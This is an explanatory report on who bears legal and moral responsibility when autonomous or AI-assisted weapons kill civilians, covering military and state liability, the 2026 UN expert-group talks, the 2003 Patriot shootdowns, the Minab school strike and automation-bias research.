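Military law is better suited to punishing carelessness. To prove dereliction under Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal law of the US armed forces, prosecutors must show that the accused had a duty, knew or reasonably should have known of it, and failed to perform it through wilfulness, neglect or culpable inefficiency. The duty can come from a regulation, an order, a standard procedure or the custom of the service. Someone who tried hard but lacked the ability to do the job is not derelict.

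In the United States, the maximum sentence for negligent dereliction of duty is three months' confinement, or 18 months if it results in death or grievous bodily harm. Prosecutors can also charge negligent homicide. In the United Kingdom, section 15 of the Armed Forces Act 2006 makes it an offence to perform a duty negligently, punishable by up to two years in prison.

If the British operator had typed the wrong coordinates and failed to check them, a court-martial could convict the operator without proof of a wish to harm civilians. An order from the colonel to launch would not excuse the carelessness. But in the case described, everyone did what their duties required, so there is no offence to charge.

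Whether anyone can be convicted of these offences depends heavily on how a unit divides its work. In the rocket-launcher mission, nobody had the job of looking for civilians after launch, so it would be hard to convict anyone of failing to do it. This gives a headquarters a slightly perverse incentive to leave duties vague, because assigning them clearly exposes its own people to prosecution if they neglect them. Congress or a defence ministry could reduce this incentive by holding commanders responsible for failing to assign the necessary tasks.

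### Does the state have to pay?

A state is responsible under international law for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations. The conduct of a British brigade's soldiers on duty is attributable to the United Kingdom, even if they exceed their orders. The work of a private company's software engineers is attributable to the state only in certain circumstances, for instance when the state directs them. Even if their work were not attributable to it, the United Kingdom would still be responsible for its own decision to use the company's product.

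Proving a breach is harder. The duty to take feasible precautions is about how people behave, and the brigade behaved well. Lawyers disagree about whether an honest and reasonable mistake that kills civilians, as this one killed two, breaches the rule against attacking them. Some say the rule forbids making civilians the object of an attack, and the brigade's intended target was a launcher. Others say state responsibility needs no fault, so hitting civilians is enough. Bo and colleagues list this among the open problems with autonomous weapons, because unpredictable behaviour may produce more unintended incidents.

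Even a clear breach might not help the workers' families. International law mostly leaves it to their government to bring a claim, and the families often cannot sue in domestic courts. The US government is immune from claims arising out of combat in wartime, and judges have extended similar protection to manufacturers. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court ruled that families of people killed when a US warship shot down an Iranian airliner could sue neither the government nor the companies that built the ship's Aegis system. Congress lets the Pentagon make condolence payments, but these are voluntary and are not an admission of fault.

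The next table shows how the likely outcome of the drilling-truck case would change if the facts were different. It leaves out negligent homicide and other ordinary crimes.

| What happened | War crime | Command responsibility | Military offence | State responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone followed procedure | No | No | No | Disputed |
| The operator carelessly loaded the wrong area | No | No | Probably, by the operator | Likely |
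| The colonel launched despite a known 50 percent error rate and a drilling crew nearby | Depends on whether recklessness is enough | A superior, only if the colonel's act was a crime | Probably, by the colonel | Very likely |
| A captain set the munition to hunt ambulances, and the colonel knew and did nothing | Yes, by the captain | Yes, for the colonel | Yes, by both | Yes |

Autonomy creates much less difficulty in the last row than in the first. A person who deliberately uses a machine to murder people is still guilty of murder, and a log might make the case easier to prove.

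### Is there a responsibility gap?

The alleged responsibility gap is the situation in which a machine causes a wrong for which no person can fairly bear responsibility. The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term in 2004. The paper was about learning machines in general, and its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which includes being able to predict its behaviour.
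2. A machine that keeps learning changes its own behaviour after it leaves the factory.
3. Neither its maker nor its operator can then predict what it will do, so neither has enough control.
4. The machine cannot bear responsibility itself.
5. So for some of the things it does, nobody is responsible.

Matthias thought society would have to give up such machines or accept the gap. In 2007 another philosopher, Robert Sparrow, applied a similar argument to weapons in a paper called *Killer Robots*:

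1. A war can be fought justly only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it.
2. The programmers cannot, if they warned the buyer of the risks and the weapon makes choices they could not foresee.
3. The commander cannot, if the weapon really chooses its own targets, since the orders did not determine the choice.
4. The machine cannot, because punishment means nothing to something that cannot suffer.
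5. There is nobody else.
6. So it is wrong to use such weapons.

The munition's software in the drilling-truck case stays the same during the mission, so Matthias's second premise doesn't apply to it. Nobody could have predicted that it would hit that particular truck, but the colonel knew roughly how often it made mistakes and could limit where it searched, which is a form of control. Gunners don't know exactly where each shell will land either, and people still hold them responsible for where they aim.

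Sparrow accepts that a commander can take responsibility for the risk that an ordinary weapon goes astray, but argues that this becomes less fair as the weapon's choices become more its own. He has in mind a future machine that acts for reasons, something like a soldier. A weapon that compares images with a library is autonomous under the Pentagon's glossary, but it doesn't act for reasons. The third premise isn't true of the Harpy, even if it is true of the machine Sparrow imagines.

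The usual view that responsibility lies with whoever deploys a weapon knowing its limits seems right but incomplete. The colonel chose to take a 0.6 percent risk with other people's lives and should have to explain why. But being responsible for taking a reasonable risk is different from being guilty of the deaths that follow. If the decision to launch was right, punishing the colonel because the truck happened to be there would be unfair.

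Defenders of autonomous weapons can argue that war already contains deaths for which nobody is to blame, as when a pilot reasonably mistakes a drilling truck for a missile launcher. This is a strong point, but machines could still make such deaths more common. When a pilot kills civilians, investigators can ask what the pilot saw and may find carelessness. When software makes the mistake, its error rate may have been recorded in a test report and accepted years earlier. Any carelessness is then more likely to lie with people far from the attack, such as testers who never tried the software on a drilling truck.

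### Can armies close the gap in advance?

*Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, a 2026 chapter, blames any accountability gap on "deliberate or negligent institutional choice", not the technology. If that is correct, armed forces can close the gap by assigning duties before they use the weapon. An essay from the Hoover Institution uses aviation as a model. After a crash, investigators ask whether the user or the equipment failed, and use logs to find out who provided poor training or a faulty part. The essay argues that human control may be nearly impossible to establish at the moment of use alone, but possible over the weapon's whole life.

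Assigning duties would help in many cases. If an official had a duty to test the munition against every common type of farm and construction vehicle but skipped drilling trucks, that official could be held to account for the two deaths.

Responsibility spread over a long chain of people may be hard to piece together. Bo and colleagues note that when several people each carry out part of a legal duty, it can be unclear when and where the breach occurred, or how one person's breach connects to another's. Digital logs might help investigators trace decisions, though AI whose workings nobody can explain might hinder them. Duties also cover only the failures that the people who wrote them thought of. If the test list was sensible and drilling trucks were rare, everyone may have done their duty even though the workers were killed.

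*Accountability for the Taking of Human Life with LAWS in War* finds existing forms of accountability insufficient for lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) and proposes "imputed accountability", a way of identifying who ought to answer for actions that those forms don't cover. The British duty holder is a partial precedent, since that officer also answers for risks that other people's work creates. A military could fairly require such an officer to explain the deaths, meet the families and change the procedure, but imprisoning an officer who was not personally at fault would be hard to justify.

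### What if the state paid without anyone being at fault?

The American law professor Rebecca Crootof accepts that an autonomous weapon might seriously violate the law of war without anyone having acted intentionally or recklessly, which would leave nobody criminally liable. In a 2016 article, Crootof proposed that states should be liable for "war torts", an idea borrowed from domestic tort law, which makes people pay for harm they cause. A state could have to compensate civilians, just as a factory owner may have to compensate an injured neighbour without having committed a crime.

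The 2016 proposal concerned serious violations, so it might not cover the drilling-truck case, where any violation is disputed. In 2022 Crootof extended the idea to lawful acts that harm civilians. Under that version, the families would need to show only that British forces caused the deaths.

Of the replies, this is the best for the families. It also gives the state some reason to improve its weapons, though perhaps not much. Suppose the United Kingdom had to pay £200,000 for each death. If each mission had a 0.6 percent chance of killing two people, the expected cost would be £2,400, which is probably small next to the price of the munition. To change many designs, compensation would have to be much higher, or the payments would have to be public and embarrassing.

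Governments have reasons to resist war torts. They would have to pay compensation even for lawful attacks, and an enemy could flood them with false claims that are hard to check in a war zone. Critics may also object that a rich state could treat the payments as a fee for killing civilians, so compensation should not replace prosecution when someone is at fault. No treaty yet creates war torts, so victims' families depend on the uncertain rules of state responsibility and on voluntary payments.

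### Will the nearest operator get the blame?

The responsibility gap is the danger that nobody will be responsible, but the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish has described the opposite danger, that someone who had little control will be blamed. She calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A human operator absorbs the blame for an accident, which protects the reputation of the technology and the organization behind it.

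Elish developed the idea from civilian accidents, including the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Public accounts of both focused on human error, although automated systems had shaped what the operators knew and could do. A few well-known accidents can't show how often this happens or whether military courts would make the same mistake. But armed forces do have a motive to blame the operator, because retraining or removing one sergeant is easier than withdrawing a weapon the whole army has bought.

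The operator in the drilling-truck case would have faced greater legal risk if the link had worked. Suppose the camera showed the truck for four seconds before impact, and an order to abort took two seconds to reach the munition. The operator would have had two seconds to notice that the "launcher" was a drilling mast. An investigator who can pause the video may find the mast obvious. Formally, the weapon would have been under human supervision, and the operator would be the person who failed to stop it.

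A fair court would ask what a reasonable operator could have done in two seconds, and would probably acquit an operator who had only that long to act. Administrative measures are a greater risk to the operator, since a commander can reprimand a soldier or withdraw a qualification with much less proof than a conviction requires. An inquiry should therefore establish how long the operator had, what was on the screen, and whether the operator had authority to abort alone. It should also examine the conduct of the people who decided that two seconds was enough.

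Giving the operator an abort button can make this problem worse if the operator can rarely use it, because the button makes the person with the least time to think responsible on paper.

### What have governments agreed?

The main talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* traces the expert group on the subject to a 2016 decision. In 2019 the treaty's members endorsed eleven guiding principles that the group drew up.

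Principle (b) requires that people keep responsibility for decisions on using weapons throughout a weapon's life cycle, because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". Principle (d) requires states to ensure accountability under international law, including by operating these weapons within "a responsible chain of human command and control". The principles are not binding. Bo and colleagues write that it is still unclear what a responsible chain looks like for an autonomous weapon. The brigade had such a chain, but it still isn't obvious who should be held responsible for the two deaths.

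The GGE on LAWS put more detail into its December 2025 draft. Under the draft, states "must" ensure individual accountability, prevent and suppress violations, and have effective internal mechanisms for investigating and reporting incidents that may involve violations. They "should" also provide understandable controls, guidance and training. The duty to investigate is probably the most useful, because without an investigation nobody would learn that drilling trucks confuse the software. The duty to ensure individual accountability can achieve less than its wording suggests, because a state can make the colonel explain the decision but cannot properly convict someone who committed no offence.

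Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) argues that meaningful responsibility requires meaningful human control over the weapon. The drilling-truck case partly supports this, because the limits on area and time make the colonel easier to hold responsible than if the munition could have searched anywhere for a month. But even with human control, an attack can go wrong without anyone being to blame.

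The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The following week its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, told governments that the agreed elements include measures on responsibility and accountability, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) welcomed the report's statement that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment, but found the text "significantly watered down". Russia, the United States and others had succeeded in removing references to ethical considerations, to design and development, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability.

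Losing traceability matters most for liability, because if nobody can reconstruct why the munition chose the drilling truck, investigators will struggle to tell a design fault from an operator's mistake. The change came very late. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript from the day before the report's adoption, shows Peru still praising the draft's provisions on traceability.

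The *Washington Post* reported that the United States and Russia also forced the removal of a requirement that people review targets selected by AI, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). Tan Jingjing's Xinhua report on the same investigation, *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026), adds that each country brought about ten lawyers to a closed meeting and that smaller delegations could not keep up with the changes.

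The report's description of an autonomous weapon may also complicate liability. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari explains that the description covers weapons and technological components "operating together", whereas earlier drafts required them to be functionally integrated. In a network, one sensor might find a target, a second confirm it and a third device fire, and the combination could change from one attack to the next. Sari notes that it may not be possible to determine in advance which combination makes up the weapon. It would then be equally hard to say in advance who operates it.

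Some governments joined the consensus only after limiting what it meant. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey said that the agreed elements create no new legal obligations, and that even the paragraphs containing "must" only reflect duties each state already has. If other states read the text the same way, the report will serve mainly as a guide to existing law.

### What happened at the November 2026 review conference?

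Supporters of a treaty wanted the CCW's review conference in Geneva to start negotiations on a binding protocol. Instead, on 21 November the conference gave the expert group a mandate for 2027 and 2028 to elaborate an instrument on autonomous weapons, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Governments postponed deciding whether that instrument will be binding.

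The treaty's 128 members act by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons.

In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) describes how the text changed overnight. At about two in the morning, the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions" was gone. Løvold, who favours binding rules, calls the result a non-committal process that gives Russia and the United States a veto. The Swiss government, whose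 ambassador presided, called it a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

Løvold's judgment seems more accurate, since the expert group had already spent three years formulating elements of an instrument. But the Russian position has some basis, because the law of war does apply to these weapons and a new protocol would not necessarily have made anyone guilty in the drilling-truck case. Its main benefit for liability would probably have been more exact duties. For example, a rule requiring states to keep records of target selection would be much easier to enforce than a general duty to take feasible precautions.

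Governments can do some of this without a treaty. If the United Kingdom wrote a record-keeping rule into its military orders, a soldier who ignored it could soon face a court-martial. Such a rule would bind only British forces, and a later government could withdraw it. Countries that want a binding treaty could negotiate one outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, as Løvold urges. Russia and the United States could not veto that treaty, but it would not bind them unless they joined.

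## Can people carry out the duties assigned to them?

Courts judge operators and commanders partly by what they could reasonably have done. The rules on autonomous weapons also depend on a trained person noticing a mistake in time to stop it. American forces made fatal mistakes in Iraq in 2003 and in Iran in 2026 although people were in a position to prevent them. These cases and several experiments suggest that human supervision works only under fairly demanding conditions.

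### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The Tornado came first, in the early hours of 23 March, Kuwaiti time. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) gives this sequence:

1. Ground crew checked the jet's IFF (identification friend or foe), a device that answers coded radio queries so that friendly forces can recognize the aircraft. It passed. It failed at some later point, probably because it lost power, and the aircrew did not know.
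2. Returning from Iraq, the Tornado began to descend towards its base in Kuwait from about 18,000 feet.
3. The Patriot's computer compared the flight path with stored criteria and classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The symbol on the screen showed a missile coming directly at the battery.
4. The crew queried the track by IFF and got no answer.
5. They had about one minute to decide. The rules of engagement let the battery fire in self-defence.
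6. They fired, and the missile killed the pilot and navigator.

The crew complied with the rules of engagement, and the British board of inquiry considered them fully trained. It traced most of the causes to other people's earlier decisions. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, when they should have been based on those Iraq was known to have. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached their battalion through a neighbouring battery's radio and saw little of the wider air picture. Nobody had loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The people who wrote the procedures for returning aircraft had not accounted for where the Patriots were.

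If the crew had waited, the jet's path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it. But Patriot crews had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. As the crew saw it, waiting would have meant risking their lives on the chance that the computer was wrong, and they had no evidence that it was. It is hard to see what a conscientious lieutenant should have done differently.

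A Patriot battery shot down the F/A-18 on 2 April, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. According to Hawley's Army Research Laboratory report, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), the system misclassified the jet as a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) gives a more detailed account, in which the radar produced a false missile track and the battalion told a battery to make its launchers ready. The battery was in automatic mode, so the system fired as soon as the launchers were ready, although nobody had ordered it to, and the interceptors hit the F/A-18. If this account is right, the crew had no chance to stop the launch unless they remembered which mode they were in.

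The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, looked at both cases. Its full report is classified, and the public summary doesn't give the time available in the second case. The board identified three main weaknesses:

- **Identification.** The encrypted IFF mode performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. The board was "puzzled" that nobody had made a determined effort to fix it.
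- **Communication.** Air defence systems did not share what they saw nearly as well as people assumed, so a Patriot battery could be "very much alone".
- **Control.** The system was largely automatic and its operators had learned to trust the software. This would suit a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties.

Trusting the system seemed reasonable partly because errors were rare relative to the number of flights. Two aircraft were lost in 41,000 flights, so if each flight counts as one chance to make a mistake, the Patriots were right 99.995 percent of the time. But American batteries fired in only 11 engagements, and two of those (18 percent) were against friendly aircraft. A crew could therefore go through the whole war without seeing an error, yet if it fired at a target, there was a substantial chance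 that the target was friendly.

Hawley's work began when the general in charge at Fort Bliss, the Army's air defence centre, asked for help with what he called an "absolute trust in automation". Hawley's team read the inquiries, interviewed experts and watched crews train. They found that earlier tests had shown that the software could misclassify aircraft, but operator training did not cover this. Crews practised fixed drills, and the Army tended to put inexperienced people in key posts. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), another cause was that the officers in charge of Patriot crews had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to follow other air traffic had "atrophied".

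Neither public summary names anyone as culpable or mentions a punishment. Hawley warned against putting too much blame on the operators, who had done what the Army taught them. This restraint at least avoided unfairly blaming the nearest person for a badly designed system. But the public record doesn't show anyone being held responsible for the overly broad criteria or the years of inaction on IFF.

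The U.S. Army later reported changes to Patriot hardware, software and tactics. Hawley's team had recommended redesigning the operators' role so that soldiers actually made the firing decisions, and building more expert crews. The Defense Science Board also wanted more operator control, and training with "unbriefed surprises". The British reviewing commander recommended an IFF check with every aircraft after take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. The British fixes may be more dependable, since a cockpit warning works whether or not the crew on duty is experienced.

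### What is known about the Minab strike?

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, a missile strike destroyed much of the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died, according to Cohen's July CNN report, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. Earlier counts ranged from about 165 to 175. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a military investigation had preliminarily found the United States responsible. The Pentagon has not published its findings, so most of what follows comes from officials who spoke anonymously.

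The weapon used in the Iranian school strike was a Tomahawk cruise missile, which flies to a location that people have selected and does not choose its own target. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) cites a person familiar with the strike who said the building was an approved target and the military had identified it as a factory. Opinio Juris' *The Iranian School Strike* (2026) treats the attack on the building as deliberate, though based on a mistake about what the building was.

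The evidence that outdated data contributed is strong. The school had once been part of a naval base, but a wall had separated it from the base since 2015, and a play area is visible on Google Earth from 2017. Each entry in the American target database is assigned to an agency that must keep it current. A person who spoke to the Post said the agency responsible for the school's entry was probably either Central Command's intelligence staff or the Defense Intelligence Agency. So an agency had a formal duty to update the entry, but it isn't publicly clear which one.

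A July 2026 letter from Senator Kaine's office cites public reporting that an analyst had questioned the building's status as early as 2019. The Decoder, drawing on an *LA Times* investigation, reports that the analyst's note was stored in a tool that was not linked to the target database. The analyst apparently did the job, but the warning never reached the people choosing targets.

CNN's sources made a more serious allegation to Cohen. They said that senior commanders, for "expediency", bypassed warnings in the databases that information on possible targets was severely out of date. If this is true, these commanders knowingly took a risk, which is worse than failing to notice one. Investigators would still need to establish how specific the warnings were. A commander would learn much less from a label marking thousands of entries as old than from a note that one building might be a school.

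The role of AI is less certain. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior officials said the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. Maven used Anthropic's AI model Claude, and the Post's sources said that it suggested targets and supplied coordinates. This doesn't establish that Maven or Claude proposed the school as a target. The United States had been building target lists for a war with Iran for decades, and a former senior defence official told the Post that they would be surprised if the building wasn't already on one. AI could still have contributed indirectly, by helping staff prepare strikes faster than analysts could recheck old entries.

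American procedures require people to vet and approve every target, normally at the level of a three-star officer. Nobody has publicly identified who approved the target in Minab. Admiral Cooper has said that humans always make the final decision. That may well be true of Minab, but a human decision would have protected the children only if the person deciding had better information than the database. Suppose three reviewers each miss a wrong entry one time in ten. If they check different evidence and their mistakes are independent, all three will miss it only one time in a thousand. But if they all read the same entry describing a factory, they will probably all approve it, so the second and third reviews add almost no protection.

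Lack of time is a weaker excuse here than it was for the Patriot crew. American forces reportedly carried out about 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours. If comparing each target with recent satellite pictures took 20 minutes, a figure invented for illustration, checking 1,000 targets would take about 333 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 42 analysts. Although staff added hundreds of targets in the last weeks before the war, the United States and Israel chose when to start, and commanders had the most time to check the opening strikes.

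### Who has answered for Minab?

So far, nobody has publicly accepted responsibility for the strike on the school. President Trump initially said that Iran had done it. By July he accepted that old intelligence or a mistake by US forces was "possible", but told Fox News that nobody would ever be able to say what happened. The Associated Press (2026) reported that month that the administration had not directly accepted blame, although the military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been hit.

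The Pentagon gave the formal investigation to a general from outside Central Command. An official told Michigan Public (2026) that investigators would interview planners, commanders and the people who carried out the strike. The general submitted a report in April. According to Cohen, Central Command then kept the report and restricted access to the interviews, and leaders had still not ordered the fuller intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike. A US official denied that anything was wrong, saying that the independent investigation replaced the review and that the failures went back years and needed more examination. That explanation is plausible, but Central Command's own staff may be among those at fault, so it is a poor choice to control the report.

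In October, *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (Common Dreams, 2026) reported that the Pentagon would not release the findings before the November midterm elections. The Pentagon appears not to have released them by early December.

Outside lawyers have mostly focused on the duty to take precautions, which binds the United States under customary law. Opinio Juris argues that the strike almost certainly breached that duty, and Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion based on the outdated intelligence. Such a breach would make the United States responsible as a state, but it would not settle whether any individual committed a crime. ProPublica quotes Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, describing "zero accountability" in a broader criticism of how the country now fights.

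The defence official quoted by NOTUS placed responsibility on the operator and the chain of command. For Minab, that would mean the officer who approved the target and the commanders above that officer. It doesn't clearly include the agency that should have updated the entry, or whoever left the 2019 note in a separate tool.

### How far do people rely on automated advice?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its performance justifies. It can make people overlook a fault because no alarm sounded, or act on a false alarm despite evidence against it.

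Experienced professionals can also rely too heavily on automation. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues had 25 airline pilots fly a simulator in which the automation sometimes failed. The pilots missed about 55 percent of the failures that the system did not announce. When a false engine-fire warning appeared, they shut the engine down although other instruments showed nothing wrong, and some later remembered supporting signs that had not appeared.

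The same experiment tested whether responsibility makes people more careful. Telling pilots that they would have to account for their performance made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt personally accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but they may simply have been more careful people. In a later experiment with students, Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick (2000) found fewer errors when participants had to answer for their overall performance or their accuracy. Assigning responsibility may therefore help a little, particularly if people know exactly what they must answer for, but it seems unwise to depend on it.

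Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 directive, and Lauren Kahn ran an experiment with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. Some then received advice, described as coming from either a human analyst or an AI, and could change their answer. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The difficulty of the task also affected how much people relied on the advice.

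A short introductory course might leave a crew more trusting than no course at all. The experiment doesn't prove this, because it compared people who already differed in their knowledge and did not train anyone.

*Overtrust in AI recommendations about whether or not to kill* (Colin Holbrook and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with more than 500 people in total. Participants briefly saw pictures marked as enemies or civilians, then had to identify one of them and decide whether to fire from a simulated drone. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random, so its advice was useless. When it disagreed, people changed their minds in most cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70 percent to about 50 percent.

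Advice from real systems is usually better than random, which can make the remaining errors harder to catch. Ericka Rovira, Kathleen McGarry and Raja Parasuraman (2007) gave 18 people a simulated command task with software that was right either 60 or 80 percent of the time. When the more reliable software was wrong, it hurt people's performance more if it recommended a decision than if it only organized the information. This suggests that a screen showing where a vehicle is and what the sensors detected may be safer than one that also recommends a strike, though the sample was very small.

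Accurate information about a machine seems to help people decide how much to rely on it. In a simulated identification task with 24 participants, Lu Wang, Greg Jamieson and Justin Hollands (2009) told half of them how reliable their electronic aid was. That half matched their reliance to the aid's actual reliability better than the others did.

Apart from the pilots, these participants were mostly students or members of the public, who were not facing an incoming missile and had not had months of training. Trained crews might check more carefully, but they might also check less, since the Patriot crews' training had taught them to trust the computer. All these experiments predate the AI tools that American staffs used in Iran, which can give fluent reasons for a recommendation as well as a label. Experiments with serving crews and targeting staff using current tools would be far more informative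 than another large survey of the public.

### Do people make fewer mistakes without automation?

People often misidentify targets even when no machine is involved, as the Ranger platoon led by Ramos did in Afghanistan in 2009. Ramos opposes letting machines make such decisions but accepts that software that flags contradictions between sources might have changed the outcome.

In April 1994, two American F-15 pilots flew past two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq and, despite seeing them with their own eyes, mistook them for Iraqi Hinds. The pilots shot both helicopters down, killing all 26 people aboard.

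People can misread data that a machine has recorded correctly. In 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The Navy's inquiry found that the ship's Aegis system had correctly recorded the airliner climbing, but crew members told the captain that it was descending towards them. They expected an attack and interpreted the data to fit that expectation. A clear display of the airliner's change in altitude might have saved it, though automatic firing might not have.

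The case for automating defense against ballistic missiles is strong. The Defense Science Board found that Patriots in 2003 engaged all nine missiles that threatened defended areas, with eight successes and one probable success, and that none of the nine caused casualties. A slower procedure might have saved the three aircrew but led to soldiers' deaths elsewhere.

People have been better than software at recognizing objects on the ground. Air Force Times cites Pentagon figures, first published in 2024, that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. These figures may well be out of date, and even a perfect image recognizer might not have saved the school in Minab if nobody had given it a recent image. Some experts later proposed automatically comparing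 the target list with public maps, which could have alerted a person to the play area.

How well an autonomous weapon performs probably depends more on how many harmless objects resemble its target than on whether the fighting is in the air or on the ground. Ramos thinks these weapons may work in the air, where there is less clutter and sensors can tell objects apart more easily, and expects them to do badly in ground combat. But in the Patriot cases, the sky over Iraq held thousands of friendly flights for every enemy missile, and a single failed transponder made one of those flights look hostile.

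### What makes supervision effective?

In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval might not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Whether approval keeps people in control depends largely on the conditions in which they give it.

A supervisor needs at least one source of information that doesn't depend on the machine's conclusion, and enough time to consult it. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute, which is enough to ask another unit about a track, but their link to other units was weak and they had already used their only working means of identification. Another minute would have helped mainly because the jet's path would have changed. At Minab, planners had far more time and could have obtained recent pictures, but the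 evidence suggests nobody used them to check the building.

Training should cover the machine's mistakes. Crews need to know which objects the software confuses and how often, and they need practice at rejecting its advice. Instructors can plant errors in exercises without warning and count how many the crew catches. Safety engineers could then use the measured catch rate to calculate the risk of an accident, instead of having to guess it. If a programme assumes that operators stop 19 of every 20 mistaken engagements, operators would have to catch 59 planted errors in a row for testers to be 95 percent confident that the true rate is at least that high. The errors would have to be hidden among many routine cases, because operators who expect one on every screen will be unusually alert.

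Even a well-trained operator with good information can fail if the workload is too high. In a hypothetical example, one operator supervises two loitering munitions. Each raises an alert about once every ten minutes, at random, and checking an alert takes 15 seconds. The chance that a new alert arrives before the operator has finished checking the last one is about 5 percent. With eight munitions, it is about 18 percent. If each munition attacks 20 seconds after its alert unless someone stops it, the operator will regularly have to choose between rushing one check and starting the next one late. Quiet periods are also a problem, because people are bad at watching a screen on which almost nothing goes wrong.

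An armed force could write these conditions into its orders by limiting the number of weapons for each operator, setting a minimum time for each check and requiring a second source. In a mass missile attack, it may be unable to meet any of them. The commander should then assume that the operator will catch few errors, and should rely on protections set in advance, such as narrower target criteria, flight routes that avoid the batteries, and a smaller area in which the weapon may fire.

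## When may or must someone stop an attack or refuse an order?

An operator who notices a mistake in time also needs the authority to act on it. The law treats stopping the weapon, questioning an order and refusing an order very differently. The table gives the American position.

| Act | Example | Legal position | If the person is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aborting an engagement | An operator diverts a munition that is diving at a combine harvester | Usually allowed, unless orders reserve the decision for someone else | A missed target, or casualties if the target was an incoming missile |
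| Asking or advising against | A crew leader tells the colonel that farmers have returned to the search area | Army doctrine encourages it, but the duty to obey continues | A delay |
| Refusing an unlawful order | A captain won't program a munition to hunt ambulances | Required if the order is clearly illegal | Possible court-martial |
| Refusing on grounds of conscience | An engineer won't work on any autonomous weapon | No defence if the order is lawful | Possible court-martial, however sincere the person is |

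### Cancelling an attack after launch

Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if they learn after launch that the target is civilian or has special protection, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive. The ICRC regards a version of this duty as customary law, which would also bind the United States. The customary version requires attackers to do "everything feasible" to stop. The treaty doesn't mention feasibility here, though it can hardly require a crew to do the impossible.

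Suspending an attack is often the better choice. If an operator isn't sure whether a vehicle is a launcher or a harvester, the munition could circle without attacking while someone checks.

The operator needs authority to abort an attack without asking permission. Suppose a munition is 1,200 metres from its target and closing at 60 metres per second, which leaves 20 seconds. The operator takes 5 seconds to recognize that the target is a harvester, and the abort signal takes 2 seconds to arrive. If the operator also has to spend 15 seconds getting a colonel's permission, the signal arrives 2 seconds after impact.

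The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) reports that human operators supervise almost all current autonomous weapons in real time and can intervene. Its examples include close-in guns that defend ships against missiles. Intervening is harder when a weapon flies beyond its crew's reach.

### What if nobody can recall the weapon?

In the rocket-launcher mission, jamming cut the link seven minutes before the harvesters drove in, so the crew could not have cancelled the attack. They could have tried to restore the link, perhaps through a relay aircraft, and held back any further munitions. Otherwise, the duty to cancel had to be considered in decisions made before launch.

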